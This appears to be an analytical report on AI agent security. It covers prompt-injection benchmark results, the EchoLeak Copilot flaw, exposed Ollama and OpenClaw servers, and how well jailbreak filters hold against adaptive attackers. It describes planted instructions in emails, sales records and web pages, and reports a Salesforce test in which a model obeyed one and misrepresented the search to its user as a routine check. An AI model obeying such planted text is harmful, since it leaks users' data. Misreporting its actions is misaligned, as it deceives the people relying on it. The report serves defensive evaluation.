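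OpenAI's results suggest that instructions hidden in retrieved text are harder to resist than direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its higher-ranking instructions, but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. The failure rate for hidden attacks, 2.87%, was roughly 300 times the rate for direct ones, though the two tests may not be equally difficult.

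A chatbot that ranks an instruction wrongly writes a bad answer, but an agent writes a tool call. The program then runs the call with all the agent's permissions, because a call caused by a stranger's email looks the same as one the user wanted. Anthropic considers browser agents especially exposed. Every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry an instruction, and a browser lets the agent fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

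### Success rates in 2026

Some of the most detailed figures are in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but the older card is still useful because it covers the model and its safeguards separately. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Another, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

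| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | None (auto mode) |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios (probes) |
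| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios (probes) |

Which column applies depends on the product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the probes. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, where it used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic says it runs the probes in "many" of its products, so a firm that builds its own agent on the developer interface should assume the column without safeguards applies until it has checked.

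The security firm Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make payments. No attack succeeded within 15 attempts when Fable 5.1 was using ordinary software tools. The success rate was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when the model was operating a screen.

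Other developers' models did worse on the same benchmark. The strongest was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison and had an interest in the result, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The conditions seem to favour the competitors somewhat, since Gray Swan tested their models through public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without its probes. The comparison predates Gemini 4.

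Tests on office work are less reassuring than the zero result for software tools. Reco, a security vendor, tested the earlier Fable 5 in a Salesforce agent that handles sales records. It planted a fake routing note in one customer's record, with instructions to look up another company's deals. The system prompt said to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. Fable 5 ran the search anyway and presented it to the user as a check to avoid interfering with an existing deal. One success isn't enough to estimate how often the attack works, but it shows that an instruction in the system prompt can't be relied on to prevent it.

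PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company, which also sells security services, says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. If that is right, Google's model resists most published attacks very well, but attacks can still succeed in a more realistic test.

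### When a safeguard against misuse helps the attacker

Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in coding come from Opus 4.8, an older model that is much easier to fool and takes over when Fable's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

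So a safeguard against malicious users made the product easier to attack through planted text. The results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier chose which requests it answered and may have sent the attacks that would have worked best to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.2 still falls back on Opus 4.8, so its users may be exposed too.

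On the Gray Swan benchmark, the handover made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that the older model answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. The weakness showed up only when the attacker could practise, so a firm using only the benchmark would have missed it.

Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan had trained the attacking program on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and the program got 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. This argument is fair for a custom agent inside one company, but weaker for a popular coding product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private before sending anything to a victim.

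### The trend since 2025

Browser agents have improved the most. When Anthropic launched its improved browser extension in late 2025, it tested it against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, so the older model with the new safeguards was less vulnerable than the newer model alone.

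By July 2026, attacks on browser agents had also improved. Against Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, attacks succeeded in only one scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

The same July tests show that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, obeyed the planted instruction in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model. A newer model isn't necessarily much harder to fool either. On the Gray Swan benchmark as it stood in July, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6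 Sol, according to Anthropic.

Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed 2.87% of the time in a different test, but if repeated attempts similarly raise an attacker's chance of success, that low rate would not justify leaving an agent unprotected.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. Anthropic warns, however, that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested. Models that resist planted instructions often refuse misuse too, but a developer can improve one while the other gets worse, as happened with Opus 5.5.

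Attackers have also improved. In the coding tests, the first attacking program succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Even with the probes on, the new version succeeded at least once in every scenario. A score of zero, like the one for Opus 4.6 in coding in February, can therefore mean that nobody has yet built a good enough attack.

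The same caution applies to the browser results with auto mode, where Fable 5.1's zero comes from 110 scenarios. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios were $p$, the chance of seeing none in 110 would be $(1-p)^{110}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 2.7%. So even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet, one in 40 could still be vulnerable. Anthropic also created the attacks by testing them on an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.

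### What the OpenClaw evaluation measured

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that can use the files, browser and command line of the computer it runs on. Several companies have built products on it. For *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (April 2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five of these products. Attacks succeeded most often against QClaw, a Tencent version that people can control through WeChat, where about 55% worked. The lowest rate was 16%, for MaxClaw, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

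The 55.1% figure measures how often the agent carried out harmful or suspicious commands, but it doesn't show that the agent took those commands from a stranger's document. Each of the evaluation's 13 categories is something an intruder might want to achieve, such as finding passwords or moving to another machine, and the examples are instructions to the agent to do these things. None of the categories is prompt injection, which appears only in a separate analysis of how risks spread through an agent, as one way such commands could arrive.

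Five categories come closest to plain over-permission, meaning that the agent can reach more than its task requires and nothing stops it:

- obtaining passwords and other credentials, where 85.71% of attacks on QClaw succeeded
- exploring the computer and its network (82.76%)
- sending data out (80.00%)
- moving to other machines (66.67%)
- collecting sensitive files (54.55%)

Most of the other categories, such as preparing an attack, hiding traces or destroying data, mainly test whether the model refuses. The groups overlap, because a model that refused everything suspicious would do well in all 13 categories, whatever its permissions. Administrators also have legitimate reasons to ask for a network to be explored, which helps explain why every product did badly in that category.

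The evaluation is still relevant to injection because it shows what could happen after a planted instruction has worked. If QClaw mistakes a stranger's command for its user's, apparently little would stop it from sending the data out. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini sent no data out in any of its cases.

The products ran different models, so their ranking doesn't show which company built the safest software. In one comparison that avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues tested the same model, Kimi K2.5, in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a cloud product from the model's developer. Attempts to move to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. A buyer who checks only which model an agent uses can therefore miss most of the risk.

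### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

One of the best-known cases in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats, which by default included emails sent from outside the organisation. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, showed that an outsider could hide instructions in an email to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker. Cross describes the theft as needing no user interaction, meaning that the employee didn't have to click on anything.

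Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customer had been affected. The known harm was a period of exposure. In an organisation with default settings, any stranger could send text to an assistant that could read internal documents. The fix closed one route by which data could leave, but it could not make the model reliably tell an outsider's email from an employee's request.

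### Whether training can be enough

The Decoder suggested that the problem is close to solved, at least for browsers, after no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It called the result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Models can learn to ignore most planted instructions. If attacks succeed rarely enough, an organisation could accept the remaining risk, just as it accepts that some fraudulent emails will fool its staff.

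But training doesn't fully explain Opus 5's rate of zero, which it achieved only with auto mode on. Mythos 5 also had a rate of zero with auto mode on, but it obeyed almost a third of the attacks without it. The second half of auto mode blocks dangerous actions, so it limits what the agent may do. This limit is less reliable than withholding a permission, because the classifier that enforces it can also make mistakes.

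Others think focusing on the model is a mistake. Rebholz, in *You Don't Need Prompt Injection to Compromise Agentic Systems*, calls prompt injection one of the greatest risks to agents and also "the greatest distraction in securing these systems". He compares defences around the model to tiny shields against individual bullets, and would rather build a bunker. Rebholz writes for a security vendor, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no commercial interest, also wants ordinary code to limit the damage.

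Much of the disagreement is about what a low attack success rate means. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time and an attacker emails 10,000 people whose agents read their mail. On average, ten agents would obey. But 0.1% is an average over many different attacks, most of which never work. An attacker who finds one that works will send it to everyone, and since all 10,000 agents may run the same model, it could work on a large share of them. The average rate is a reasonable estimate of how often a random attack succeeds, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many agents would obey in the worst case.

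Limits on what an agent can do can't replace training either. In Reco's test, the agent was allowed to search for deals because its job required it. A stricter program could have confined each search to the customer in question, but then the agent couldn't have run the same search for a salesperson who wanted it. If a hidden instruction only makes the agent distort a summary, the agent stays within its permissions, so the model itself has to resist the instruction.

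The case for limiting an agent's access is strongest when its whole job is to read hostile text. The AI Now Institute warns that people who use agents to check outside software for security risks expose themselves to those same risks, because the software can contain instructions to the agent. Such an agent rarely needs the user's passwords or mailbox, so removing access to them would hardly affect its work.

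For coding agents, the current evidence favours limits on what the agent can do. Every Claude model that faced the stronger attacker was fooled in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. The case that training is enough would be stronger if a model were still rarely fooled by an attacker who had practised on it with all its safeguards running. Until then, a firm can reasonably rely on training and probes for an agent whose worst mistake is a bad summary, but not for one that can pay the invoices it reads, unless a person approves each payment.

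## How self-hosted AI software is configured and exposed

Researchers have found tens of thousands of self-hosted AI services that accept requests from anyone on the internet. An attacker can send instructions directly to the server running the model, without hiding them in a document such as an invoice. It is unclear whether the makers' default settings are to blame, because sources contradict each other about what those defaults are.

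### What the largest scan found

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for exposed services, meaning those that anyone on the internet can reach, even if they require a password. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the typical page titles, port numbers and replies of 15 programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which nearly half (155,423) were copies of the model server Ollama. The total probably overstates the number of AI services, because it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use for other work.

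A service that appears in a search engine won't necessarily do anything for a stranger. The researchers therefore took a sample of the services for each of 13 programs and sent them requests without a password. These are the results for six of the programs:

| Program | Use | Services found | Answered at least one request | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 | 80.5% |
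| Jupyter Notebook | Programming | 24,531 | 53 of 379 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | Generating images | 15,219 | 42 of 375 | 11.2% |
| llama.cpp | Running models | 4,234 | 36 of 353 | 10.2% |
| vLLM | Running models for many users | 6,077 | 10 of 362 | 2.8% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page, often placed in front of Ollama | 37,242 | 2 of 381 | 0.5% |

The sample gives an estimate for all the Ollama servers on the list. The share that answered is $\hat p = 309/384 \approx 0.805$, and 80.5% of 155,423 is about 125,000. If the sample was random, its standard error is

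$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{384}} \approx 0.020.$$

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 84.4%, which is roughly 119,000 to 131,000 servers.

A server that answers one request may not generate text, which is what someone looking for free computing power would want. Of the 384 servers, 220 (57%) answered requests to generate text, and about 75% listed their models. The same calculation gives about 89,000 servers that would generate text, with a range of 81,000 to 97,000.

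The rates for individual requests also look less reliable than the overall rate. Only nine servers returned their version number, although 289 listed their models. Hou and colleagues suggest that administrators had locked down the version request. But few administrators would hide the version number and leave the model list open, so a fault in the test seems at least as likely.

The low rates for other programs don't prove that those programs have safer defaults. For vLLM, Hou and colleagues searched for a page title and a port number, and a machine can match both without running a working model server. In one case, 6,206 services under a single domain name shared two internet addresses. They think such clusters come from hosting companies that copy one template many times, mostly with ComfyUI, Jan (another chat program) and vLLM. Some could be decoys. If many of the vLLM listings were template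 copies or decoys, the 2.8% is not a reliable rate for real vLLM servers.

Open WebUI's 0.5% figure is easier to believe, because a chat page that requires a login would produce this result. But that login doesn't protect the Ollama server behind the page if the server has its own open port.

### Why the counts differ

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers* in January 2026. It describes a joint study with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers saw 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings.

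Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 300,000. Much of the difference comes from how long each search lasted. A brief search for one typical reply finds few servers, while the total in a study that counts every address it has ever seen keeps growing as the study runs. If an internet provider gives a home computer a new address every week, that one computer could be counted as about 42 hosts in a 293-day study.

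*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a listing of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA, and another research team's count of 152,137 over 362 days.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 155,423 (Hou and colleagues) | Up to 20 April 2025 | Every listing in FOFA |
| 175,108 (SentinelLABS) | 293 days | Every host seen at least once |
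| About 23,000 (SentinelLABS) | The same 293 days | Hosts seen more than 100 times |
| 152,137 (cited by Elzer and colleagues) | 362 days | Every server seen at least once |
| Nearly 20,000 (cited by Elzer and colleagues) | One search in 2026 | Shodan's listing |

SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. If the scans recorded each host about once a day, roughly 25,000 hosts were online on a typical day, which is close to Shodan's count. This is only a rough check because the study doesn't give the scanning frequency.

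Hou and colleagues' estimate of 125,000 servers is hard to reconcile with this, because those servers responded within a short period in spring 2025, when SentinelLABS was already scanning. FOFA may list the same machine several times, for example under its address and under a domain name, and Censys may miss machines that FOFA finds. The 95% range accounts for neither problem, only for chance in choosing the sample. The estimate is therefore better read as a count of listings that responded than of machines. Probably tens of thousands of Ollama servers are open to strangers on a given day.

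Even that includes some honeypots, which are fake servers that security researchers set up to see who attacks them. A scan can easily mistake a good one for a real server.

### What strangers do with an open server

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys that imitated Ollama without running a model, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In the 84 days to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day. A few very active addresses sent a large share of the requests, while the typical address sent only two or three. The researchers hadn't advertised the decoys, so a firm can't rely on an unadvertised address to keep strangers from finding its server.

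Most of this traffic was harmless in itself. About 79% of requests were only for information about which software and models the server had, and some of these came from search engines such as Shodan. Another 19% were for output from a model, usually something trivial such as a multiplication, presumably to test whether the server worked.

The rest were more serious and included 3,983 attempts to add, remove or change models. Nearly all of these were downloads, requested by just 45 addresses, and 501 were for models altered so that they would not refuse requests. Some visitors looked for passwords and cloud credentials or tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Others tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for a Bitcoin payment.

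Few visitors seemed interested in forbidden answers, and only 19 prompts asked for things like instructions for making drugs. The visitors seem to have wanted the computer and its credentials more than harmful text, so built-in refusals would have done little to stop them. But the decoys gave canned replies, so anyone who wanted to use a model seriously would soon have left. The study therefore probably understates how much people use open servers as free computing power.

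*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), published by Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, describes a criminal campaign that finds open AI servers, checks that they work and resells access to them. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" between December 2025 and January 2026, but many may have been simple checks if the traffic resembled that in Elzer and colleagues' study. The campaign mainly affected self-hosted systems, including ones that developers had set up for testing, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*.

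The owner of a hijacked server pays for the electricity and gets a slower model. The bill can be larger if the server forwards requests to a paid cloud model, which Ollama can do. More than 9,600 requests to the decoys specified a cloud model.

SentinelLABS considers open servers with access to tools the most severe risk. It found that 48% of hosts advertised tool use, and describes them as able to run code and reach other systems. That probably overstates the danger, because the scan couldn't detect whether a program was connected to carry out the model's tool calls. Without such a program, a stranger who asks an Ollama server to read a file through a tool gets back only the text of a tool call. The 48% is therefore the share of hosts with a model that supports tool use, and the share with real tools attached could be much lower.

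### What Ollama does by default

Hou and colleagues and SentinelLABS agree that Ollama requires no password, but they contradict each other on its default network exposure. Hou and colleagues report that it is open to the public by default. SentinelLABS reports that it listens only on the local machine unless someone changes a setting.

As SentinelLABS says, an ordinary installation of Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. To share the server, the owner sets it to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every address the machine has. By one method of classification, 56% of the servers SentinelLABS found were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so many of these owners must have opened a port as well as changing Ollama's setting.

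The defaults are different for a container, a package that runs a program in a closed-off environment with its own internal network. If the program accepted connections only from inside the container, even the machine running the container couldn't reach it. Makers of container images therefore usually set the program to listen on every address and leave users to decide which ports to open to the outside. Ollama's official image works this way, and the usual command for starting it opens the port on every address of the machine. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall in front, strangers can then reach Ollama even if the user never changed a setting. Hou and colleagues' description is accurate in this case.

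A firewall on the server itself may not protect an application that runs in Docker, the most common container software. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that Docker sends traffic for open ports along a separate route that ordinary firewall rules may not cover. An administrator could block a port and see the rule in the list while the port remains reachable.

The lack of a password makes all of these mistakes worse. Leaving it out is reasonable for a program that only its owner can reach, because a password would add work and protect against very little. But once someone changes the network address to let other machines connect, anyone who can reach the machine can use the model and may be able to delete it.

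People disagree about how to classify the lack of a password. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as a flaw, CVE-2025-63389. Hou and colleagues treat it as an insecure default. A maker could equally say that the program was safe until the user changed the address, which would make it a misconfiguration.

### What OpenClaw protects by default

OpenClaw is more dangerous to expose than a model server, because it can act on the machine it runs on. OpenClaw's *Security* says that the program ships with "conservative defaults". As of autumn 2026 that is a fair description of the defaults that control who can reach the agent:

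- The gateway, the program through which people and apps control the agent, accepts connections only from its own machine.
- The setup process creates a secret token, and the gateway refuses connections that don't have a valid one, even from the same machine.
- On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.
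- In group chats, the agent is available only to groups or people on an approved list, and it usually replies only when someone mentions it.

The agent's default permissions are much looser, letting it run any command on the owner's machine without asking. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". An older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, archived in May 2026, adds that isolating the agent from the rest of the machine is also optional.

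OpenClaw's developers reason that each gateway belongs to one person, or to a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message the agent can use its powers. On this view, an approval step would only make the owner confirm orders they had just given. Experienced Claude Code users often turned such a step off, so many OpenClaw users would probably do the same.

This works as long as the agent's instructions come only from people the owner trusts. But the agent also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that prompt injection is possible even if only the owner can message the agent. It tells users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to design the system so that this does limited damage. The default settings don't match that advice, because an agent manipulated by a planted instruction can run the attacker's command with the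 owner's permissions.

The project also normally rejects reports of prompt injection unless the attack bypasses a login, a policy or an isolated environment. The default configuration leaves approvals and isolation off, so there is often no such barrier to bypass, and a successful attack may not count as a vulnerability. This is a consistent way to sort bug reports, since no patch can make the model immune to prompt injection. But OpenClaw's defaults are still insecure against planted instructions, though reasonably secure against strangers who try to connect or send it messages.

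OpenClaw's default setting may once have been stricter. An April 2026 copy of its *Exec approvals* page says that running without approval "is now the default", which suggests a change. The page's version 2026.5.7 and a copy from late November still give the same default.

OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional alternative to running commands without approval, which the project calls YOLO. In this mode, commands on an approved list run at once, a second model reviews the others, and a person decides the uncertain cases. The post says that this mode suits businesses best and may later become the default for more users, but "We are not changing the default today." A firm that installs OpenClaw and keeps the default settings therefore doesn't get the mode that the developers consider best for businesses.

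### Reports of mass exposure

In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company found more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning and that the number kept growing as more people adopted the program. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, notes that there were reports of about 500,000 by late March.

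These numbers seem inconsistent with a gateway that listens only on the local machine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenClaw listens on every network address "out of the box", which would explain the numbers. But a security podcast on the DShield website said at about the same time that it listens only on the local machine by default. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the exposure to misconfiguration.

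The current documentation suggests that OpenClaw's defaults are much like Ollama's. On an ordinary machine, the gateway is local. When OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container and the user hasn't chosen an address, it listens on all addresses. SiliconANGLE's statement would then be true only of containers, if the February versions worked the same way. *ASTELD* is consistent with this explanation, as it attributes exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and users who open the gateway on purpose.

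Some of those users have a practical reason, since people often install OpenClaw to talk to it from their phones. A guide from Kunpeng, Huawei's server business, recommends keeping the gateway local but warns that this can break connections to WhatsApp, WeChat and other chat services, which need to send messages to the agent over the internet. For remote access, OpenClaw recommends the private networking service Tailscale, which keeps the gateway local but takes more effort than opening a port.

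None of these reports identifies the versions that the exposed copies were running, and the software was changing quickly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or notices of vulnerabilities, between 31 January and 15 April. Researchers filed 150 of them in 12 days in February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first 73. The February scans are therefore poor evidence about new installations of OpenClaw today.

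The reported share of vulnerable copies varies just as much. News reports in February gave 63%, while SecurityScorecard's article gives 35.4%. The count of 12,812 copies that an attacker could take over is 32% of the 40,214 copies, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses, so neither total produces 63%. In late March, the reports cited in *ASTELD* gave figures of more than 15,000 directly exploitable copies among about 500,000, or roughly 3%. The share may have fallen because people installed updates or new users started with newer versions. The researchers may instead have defined "vulnerable" differently.

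An exposed gateway may still require a login. The current version won't start on a non-local address unless the owner has set up a password or another form of login, so an up-to-date copy in a container should appear in a scan, but strangers shouldn't be able to get in. The headline counts don't separate these copies from the ones that let anyone in, so 500,000 greatly overestimates how many agents a stranger could control.

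### Who is responsible when a safe default changes

An administrator who reads a clear warning and opens a server anyway is mostly to blame, but few cases are that simple. Suppose a developer at the invoice firm follows a popular tutorial that says to set Ollama to 0.0.0.0 because "it doesn't work otherwise". The tutorial's author gave bad advice but has no duty to the firm, and the firm should have checked what the setting did. Ollama's makers shipped a safe default address, but they also designed the program so that one common change removes all the protection.

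The makers bear more of the responsibility when the unsafe setting comes from their own container image or instructions. A user who copies the official command hasn't really overridden the default. A hosting company that sells servers with AI software already installed also bears more of the responsibility, because its template is the default for all its customers. Hou and colleagues' clusters suggest that one bad template can expose thousands of services.

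Ten users who open their servers were probably careless, but once tens of thousands have done it, the software's makers should expect others to do it too. EU rules similarly require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable use, though they exempt many publishers of free software from the duty to ship secure defaults.

OpenClaw lets users open its gateway to the network only if they set up a login first. Someone who follows a tutorial that omits the login therefore gets an error message instead of an open server. Ollama could adopt the same rule without adding any steps for people who use it on one machine.

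Many programs connect to Ollama without a password, and requiring one for connections from other machines would break the programs that connect that way until someone updated them. Owners of private networks, where an open server may be harmless, would have to set a password they don't need. A program inside a container also can't easily detect whether its port is open to the internet, so the rule would have to cover every container. These drawbacks seem modest compared with tens of thousands of open servers, since each owner would have to set the password only once.

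A password wouldn't protect OpenClaw against planted instructions. Its maker chose to leave approvals off by default and has kept that default after building a safer one. A firm that leaves approvals off shares the responsibility, since the documentation explains the risk. But an employee who installs the program to sort a mailbox will probably never read that explanation.

Organisations still have to check their own servers, because often nobody else can warn them. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method, and even on a known network, a home connection or cheap rented server may have no security contact. A safer default in the next version wouldn't protect servers whose owners never update. A firm can find out in a few minutes whether its server is exposed by trying to connect to it without a password from outside the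 firm's network.

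## What added controls achieve and what they cost

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on default settings can add filters, limit what a model can reach, require a person's approval, or put the system behind a login and network restrictions. Each of these controls closes some of the gaps that defaults leave. Researchers have measured filters closely, but most of what they know about permissions and network limits comes from incidents and a few tests by hired attackers.

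### Filters

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the most thoroughly tested filters. They are a supplier's safeguard rather than an added control, but few firms could build a better filter, so they give an idea of the best a filter can do.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends. The other scores the answer for forbidden content as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

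In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But that contest used an earlier prototype that refused far more requests, so the results don't show that one system can resist attacks that well while keeping the increases in refusals and computing that small.

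*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixes a weakness in the first design, which judged answers without seeing the questions. It uses one classifier to read both together, which makes the system harder to fool but requires more computation. Screening in two stages then reduces the computation. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier.

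| System | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 3.5 in the last row is relative to the cost of the old classifiers, not the cost of running the model. If the first design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%. The drop in refusals is less impressive than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073%.

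The gain in robustness is also less certain than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found $\lambda = 198 \times 0.0187 \approx 3.7$ serious flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none would still have been

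$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx 0.12.$$

The new system is probably better, but there's a reasonable chance the difference is luck. Experts outside the paid contest also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so even perfect ones would leave most of a firm's problems unsolved, including fraud, planted instructions and a lawyer reading the wrong client's file. A firm can write a constitution for another subject, but it can add a probe only to a model it runs itself, because customers of a hosted model can't see its internal activations.

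### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Published filters usually do well in their makers' own tests but can fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, protective prompts and extra training. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adjusted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, and in each case at least one person in an online competition succeeded.

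The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and, in some tests, knowledge of the defence that a real attacker might lack. They tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Anthropic's results mostly measure effort, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A filter that takes 30 hours to beat is useful if the provider can close the attacker's account first.

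The two sets of filters also have different jobs. One has to catch material such as detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, which look unlike nearly everything else people ask for. The other has to catch planted instructions, which can look like ordinary office requests, such as to log a change or delete a temporary file. Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch such text without also blocking a lot more harmless text. So filters are weakest against prompt injection, the attack that a firm with an email agent has most reason to fear.

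Schulhoff, one of the paper's authors, considers filters close to useless, but the paper recommends them as an easy way to stop some unsophisticated attackers, provided that nobody relies on them alone.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The chance that an attack gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

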